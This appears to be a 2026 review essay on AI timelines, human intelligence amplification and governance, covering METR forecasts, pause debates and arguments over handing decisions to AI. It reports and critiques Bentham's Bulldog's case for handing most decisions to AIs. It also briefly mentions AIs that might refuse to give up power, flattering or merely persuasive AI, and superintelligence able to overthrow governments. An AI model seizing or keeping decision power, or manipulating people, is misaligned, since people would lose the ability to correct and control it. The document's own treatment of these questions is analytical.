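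The trend is more reliable than the exact figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long each task takes people. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. An error of that size would move the autumn 2028 date by only about four months. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that AI has almost as much trouble with a 2-minute task as with a 30-minute one. Progress through that range therefore looked more impressive than it was, but today's models are well beyond it.

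A bigger question is whether the test tasks resemble real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data from OpenAI and Google on their own staff's use of AI. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant gap of that size would delay everything by only about a year and a half, because it amounts to five extra doublings. But Naam also found that between June and October, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations, and slower growth would matter far more than a constant gap.

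METR also tested models on tasks that depend on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the AI evaluations that models designed useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers have improved AI at coding and mathematics partly by rewarding answers that a computer can check, but nobody can check a moral argument that way. AI could therefore become good enough at research to start a takeoff while still being a mediocre judge of ethics.

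### Forecasts from 2027 to 2040

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the most dramatic update. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. By this they mean that a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human team working without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Three months earlier, even the member who expected the superhuman researcher soonest gave it only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

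Their main reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative because it said the evidence could help competitors, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly.

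Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Even under their most aggressive model in August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%. Such a large surprise is a good reason to expect AI sooner, but also to doubt that an adjusted version of the same model can predict the next year. They also tried several simpler extrapolations, most of which gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. But several of the extrapolations rely on Anthropic's own figures, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

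Other well-informed people also think very short timelines are possible. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) interviewed the alignment researcher, who had just joined OpenAI's board. Christiano thought that if nobody slowed down, there was a one in three chance of a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he debates Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. They disagree mainly about whether AI can keep improving AI software very quickly with a fixed supply of computers and real-world data. Kokotajlo thinks this will more likely than not produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil puts the chance at 10% to 20%, and his median date for the full automation of work is 2040.

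Even if strong reprogenetics were available now, a child conceived in January 2027 would be 12 for most of 2040. If the method takes another ten years to develop, the oldest children will be 2 for most of that year. So amplified adults would probably arrive too late even on Erdil's forecast.

### Whether speeding up amplification still pays

TsviBT accepts that reprogenetics will be almost useless if AGI comes within 15 years. But nobody can be certain that it will, and amplified adults could still help if it comes much later. Suppose that AGI has the same chance of arriving every year, and that m is the median wait in years. The chance that it still hasn't arrived after t years is

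2^(−t/m)

The difference between its values at 40 and 50 years is the increase in the chance that amplified adults come first if they are ready a decade sooner. With a 15-year median, the increase is the roughly 6% given earlier, but other medians give very different results.

| Median wait for AGI | Amplified adults first, if they take 50 years | If they take 40 years | Gain in percentage points |
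|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | almost 0% | almost 0% | almost 0 |
| 5 years | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.3 |
| 15 years | 9.9% | 15.7% | 6 |
| 24 years | 23.6% | 31.5% | 8 |

In the table, the work looks quite valuable on Erdil's median, about 14 years away, and nearly pointless on the AI Futures Project's forecast. But a constant yearly chance is probably unfair to TsviBT, because it leaves out the possibility that today's methods will stop working. Suppose instead that AGI has an 80% chance of arriving within ten years and that, if it doesn't, progress stalls and the chance falls to 2% a year. Bringing amplification forward from year 50 to year 40 then gains about 2 percentage points, compared with only about 0.1 under a constant yearly chance that also gives 80% within ten years. Someone who expects AGI very soon should therefore still ask how likely a long stall is if they are wrong.

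TsviBT thinks a stall is quite likely, because current AI has mostly copied skills from enormous amounts of human work and learns much less efficiently than people do. TsviBT also expects AI to do little for the most important research, because a shortage of code never held that research up. The first argument has become harder to defend since AI began to make major breakthroughs in mathematics, where it had no human solution to copy. The second depends on how much AI can do without good judgement, which METR's results don't settle.

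TsviBT also argues that if amplified people are the only long-term solution, having them a year earlier is worth as much as making a halt last a year longer. In the constant-chance model the two are exactly equal, since each removes one year in which AGI could arrive first. The comparison is useful, but it assumes that amplified people would solve the problem.

### What AI can and cannot hurry

AI might speed up the biology too. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that AI will accelerate research most in fields that can advance through reasoning or simulation, and least in those that need slow or expensive experiments. Reprogenetics involves both kinds of work. AI could search genetic data for the variants that matter, design better editing tools and suggest ways to grow eggs in the laboratory. But researchers would still have to wait for cells to divide and for test animals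 to grow old enough to reveal hidden damage. Pregnancy would then take nine months, and the children would take about two decades to grow up.

Suppose the laboratory work would take ten years without AI, and the children would then take 21 years to go from conception to adulthood. If AI made the laboratory work ten times as fast, the total would fall from 31 years to 22. No further improvement in AI could bring it below 21.

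AI could in principle speed up methods for adults more, because nobody has to wait for a child to grow up, but TsviBT doesn't expect these methods to be quick either. Geneticists can study living people, who already differ in genes and intelligence, but someone testing a new brain treatment has to give it to a volunteer and perhaps wait a year for a single result. Animal tests can show whether the treatment is safe, but not whether it would make a person cleverer. Even after the treatment had worked, a volunteer might need years to develop new ways of thinking. If a method needed twelve such trials in a row, each with a year of preparation and a year of waiting, AI that eliminated the preparation would still leave twelve years of waiting.

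An AI that could do so much for biology would probably speed up progress toward AGI even more than progress toward amplified people, because software experiments are much quicker. The exception is a halt that stops developers from training stronger models but lets everyone keep using the existing ones. Biologists could then have decades of help from today's AI, an advantage a halt would not have had in 2011, when Wei Dai first proposed delaying AI.

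### A century of change in a decade

Even people who don't care which comes first need time to make decisions. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that they won't have enough, starting from the amount of thinking that goes into research. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the computing power companies have for running AI grows about 2.5-fold. Each unit of computing power can also run about ten times as many copies of a model of a given ability as it could a year earlier, so the number of copies grows about 25-fold a year.

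Suppose AI contributes as much research effort one year as all human researchers combined. If the trend continues, it will contribute 25 times as much the next year, and the total effort will be about 13 times as large. Discoveries would increase by less than that, because research also needs equipment and experiments. But MacAskill and Moorhouse predict only a tenfold acceleration, and the number of AI researchers would keep growing. They think the largest training runs can still grow about 10,000-fold before electric power and other limits stop the growth, which would take about six years at the recent rate of 4.5-fold a year.

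They illustrate the result by imagining the twentieth century sped up tenfold. The United States drops an atomic bomb on Hiroshima three months after starting the Manhattan Project. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and "filled with far more risks."

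Moral change may suffer even more than diplomacy. The same century brought wide acceptance of universal human rights, the end of the European empires and a movement for animal rights. People needed time to hear these ideas, argue about them and live with the results, and some opinions changed mainly because a younger generation replaced an older one. AI could write the arguments quickly, but it couldn't speed up the replacement of one generation by the next. This is the strongest reason to doubt condition 2 even if the takeoff lasts ten years.

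MacAskill and Moorhouse disagree with people who hope to align the first superintelligence and let it solve everything else. They argue that some dangers, such as new weapons, could arrive before anyone has a superintelligence they can trust, and that some solutions are possible only before then. The clearest case is an agreement to share power. Three companies that each have a one in three chance of winning the race might all promise this, but once one has won, it has much less reason to do so.

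For the same reason, they want people to start using AI advice tools before the pace picks up. An official who has relied on a forecasting tool for three years knows where it tends to go wrong. They also want governments to remove rules that make it needlessly hard for officials to use AI, and to keep data centres and chip factories spread across several democracies, so no small group controls them all.

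This advice was sensible in March 2025, and the case for it has become stronger since. But if Lifland and colleagues are right, there may be only months left to follow it. Developers can build a new advice tool in that time, but legislators would struggle to create a new institution, so the tools may well arrive without the institutions meant to use them.

### People who decide with the help of AI

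MacAskill and Moorhouse's tools would leave the final decisions to people, and OpenAI has taken a similar view. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Amplification fits well with such a limit, because if people were cleverer, AI could safely be cleverer too.

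This approach keeps decisions with the people who have to live with them, and lets them change their minds later. Its main weakness is that people may not be able to tell good advice from bad, as the experiments with flattering and persuasive AI suggest. Different people may also receive different advice. Wei Dai asked how Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company, answers Musk's questions about philosophy. Advisers that reinforce their users' beliefs would make people more confident without bringing them closer to agreement.

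People could also remain formally in charge after they have stopped understanding what they are deciding. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within 5 to 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science. A minister might then sign whatever an AI recommends because no one in the department can follow the reasoning.

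### Handing the decisions to AI

If people can't follow the reasoning anyway, it may seem better to let AI decide. The pseudonymous philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues for this in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), a guest essay in the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought. The essay argues that AI could be more virtuous than people, because developers can aim for virtue and evolution didn't. AI could also be more intelligent, and quick enough to make the decisions a takeoff would require.

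The AIs would reflect on moral arguments and change their priorities when the arguments were good enough, rather than simply follow present human values. Bentham's Bulldog thinks this is essential because a small philosophical mistake could waste almost everything of value in the future. In population ethics, for example, totalism adds up everyone's welfare, so any extra happy life makes the world better, while critical-level theories count an extra life as good only if its welfare is above some threshold.

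Suppose one world has a million people who each have a welfare of 5, and another has 100,000 people who each have 20. Under totalism, the worlds score 5 million and 2 million, so the first is better. A critical-level theory with a threshold of 10 subtracts 10 for each person, so the scores become minus 5 million and plus 1 million, and the first world is worse than an empty one. If AIs settled the galaxy according to the wrong theory, the loss would be enormous.

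Bentham's Bulldog wants evidence of six things before people hand over most decisions:

- *Alignment.* The AIs have no hidden plans, as shown by studying their internal workings or by good behaviour when they had a real chance to misbehave.
- *Philosophical ability.* They want to find moral truths, and professional philosophers could judge whether they are better at it than the best people.
- *Openness.* They don't want to fix their present values forever.
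- *Coherence.* Their preferences are stable and change only for good reasons.
- *Intelligence.* They are vastly more capable than people, and not just slightly better.
- *A record.* They have already made good decisions when less was at stake, for example by running a company.

Today's AI doesn't meet this standard, and Bentham's Bulldog agrees that it lacks the necessary coherence. The test of philosophical ability is also hardest to apply where it matters, when an AI reaches a conclusion that philosophers find repugnant. They can recognise that it reasons better than they do about familiar questions, but in this case they have to decide whether it has made a discovery or a mistake.

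The most serious objection is that people would lose their say. Bentham's Bulldog replies that letting people keep all the power could be worse, because if digital minds can be conscious, there may eventually be far more of them without a vote than there are people now. People could also keep control of nearby resources while AIs decide what happens in distant parts of space. And on some views, a way of making decisions is good if it leads to good decisions, whoever makes them.

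The compromise over space is attractive, since most people care far more about the Earth than about other galaxies. The argument about digital minds is less convincing. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that a handover could happen if AIs gained political rights in the ordinary way and eventually outnumbered people. But a company could make ten billion copies of one model and outvote everyone alive. To prevent that, people would have to decide which minds count and how to count copies, which are among the questions the AIs were supposed to answer.

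Bentham's Bulldog also compares a handover to representative democracy, in which voters already let others decide. But voters can remove their representatives. AIs willing to change their values might still refuse to give up power, and none of the six conditions requires that people be able to take it back.

### A pause long enough to think

Wei Dai prefers a pause of decades, during which people would also try to raise human intelligence, as in the halt-then-amplify plan. He worries that even an AI that sincerely tries to do what people want could corrupt their values by accident. People can measure progress in philosophy only by their own judgement. If developers train an AI to produce moral arguments that people approve of, it may learn to be convincing, which could be much easier than learning to be right. Users would believe they had made moral progress and have no reason to go back.

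MacAskill also favours slowing down, but he thinks a short pause would give most of the benefit. In a discussion with Wei Dai, he suggested that the value of time grows roughly logarithmically, so each doubling is worth the same. Stretching the crucial period from six months to a year would then help as much as stretching it from ten years to twenty, and would be much easier to achieve.

Wei Dai replied that several problems may all need solutions, because a mistake about any one could ruin the future. He gave an example in which the chance of solving one problem after a pause of x years is 1 − 1/2^(1 + x/10). With four such problems, if success at one doesn't affect the others, the chance of solving all of them is that number to the fourth power.

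| Length of pause | One problem solved | All four solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 6% |
| 10 years | 75% | 32% |
| 20 years | 88% | 59% |
| 30 years | 94% | 77% |

With one problem, the first decade of a pause adds 25 percentage points to the chance of solving it and the second adds half as much, but with four problems, the second decade adds slightly more than the first to the chance of solving them all. The example supports Wei Dai's claim that long pauses can be worth much more than MacAskill suggests. Short pauses still help, since a single year raises the chance of solving all four from about 6% to 8%. Campaigning for a one-year pause would be as useful as campaigning for a twenty-year one if it were about 28 times as likely to succeed.

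Cohorts of amplified adults would strengthen Wei Dai's case, because each new cohort could speed up the work. A pause that ended just before the first cohort grew up would miss most of this benefit. But he hasn't shown that people would use the time well, a doubt that also applies to the long reflection.

Another participant said that the people in charge during a takeoff would be politicians and company leaders in a hurry, and that even an imperfect AI might reason about ethics better than they do. Asked what he would do if there were no pause in AI development, Wei Dai said he would prioritize AI's ability to give good strategic advice over its philosophical ability, because he had come to believe people are terrible at strategy. Someone with a billion dollars to spend could start by asking the AI what questions to ask it.

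He also noticed that AI might speed up philosophy more than science, since philosophers don't have to wait for experiments. If so, condition 2 might take less time than the history of moral change suggests. But people would still have to check the arguments and persuade one another, so the speedup helps most if they are willing to trust conclusions they haven't worked through themselves.

### Whether anyone could bind the companies

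Condition 4 requires moral conclusions to bind those who build and direct the most powerful AI, and a public argument in November 2026 gave an early indication of whether it can hold. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will hand authority to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Mills also cited Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in February that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. Amodei had added elsewhere that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI both spoke against a handover, without naming Anthropic.

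Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. According to Castro, Amodei said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", and that society should not give up self-determination for the sake of efficiency or security. He distinguished between letting AI govern society and letting it finish a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused unnamed rivals of talking about human control while building much the same products. Axios stood by its report.

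Amodei's distinction is clear for a single car but much less clear when a city uses AI to assign police patrols, school places and hospital beds. Each of these is a task, and a person may approve every one, but together they are a large part of governing. A society could hand over most of its moral decisions to AI this way without voting to do so.

The leaders' public positions are close enough that they might accept a common rule, but their employees may see things differently. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes an employee of a large AI company who didn't want a permanent AI ruler but could see no other outcome once superintelligence exists. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls this attitude the "silent consensus" and says people share it because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean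 Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). That is a bad sign for condition 4, because people who think the outcome is fixed have little reason to wait for everyone else's moral conclusions.

*Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (Williams, 2026) cites Teslo's estimate that 30% to 40% of the AI safety community supports a handover, and adds that the idea is extremely unpopular with the public. The estimate is one writer's impression, and Williams is openly hostile to the idea. But if the gap between insiders and the public is close to that large, it matters a great deal who makes the decision.

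At present the companies mostly decide for themselves. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", defined as progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much. Cotra (2026) reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company told prospective investors it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't involved in its assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. The company wrote the threshold, judges when it has reached it, and had the right to redact evidence that others could use to dispute its judgement.

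According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026), Amodei does accept that AI may need restrictions on recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI builds the next. Anthropic had said that its model Claude already wrote more than 90% of the company's code in September. OpenAI's proposed limit on superintelligence would restrict much the same thing. But a company that was alone in keeping to either limit would risk falling behind the others, so governments would probably need to enforce both.
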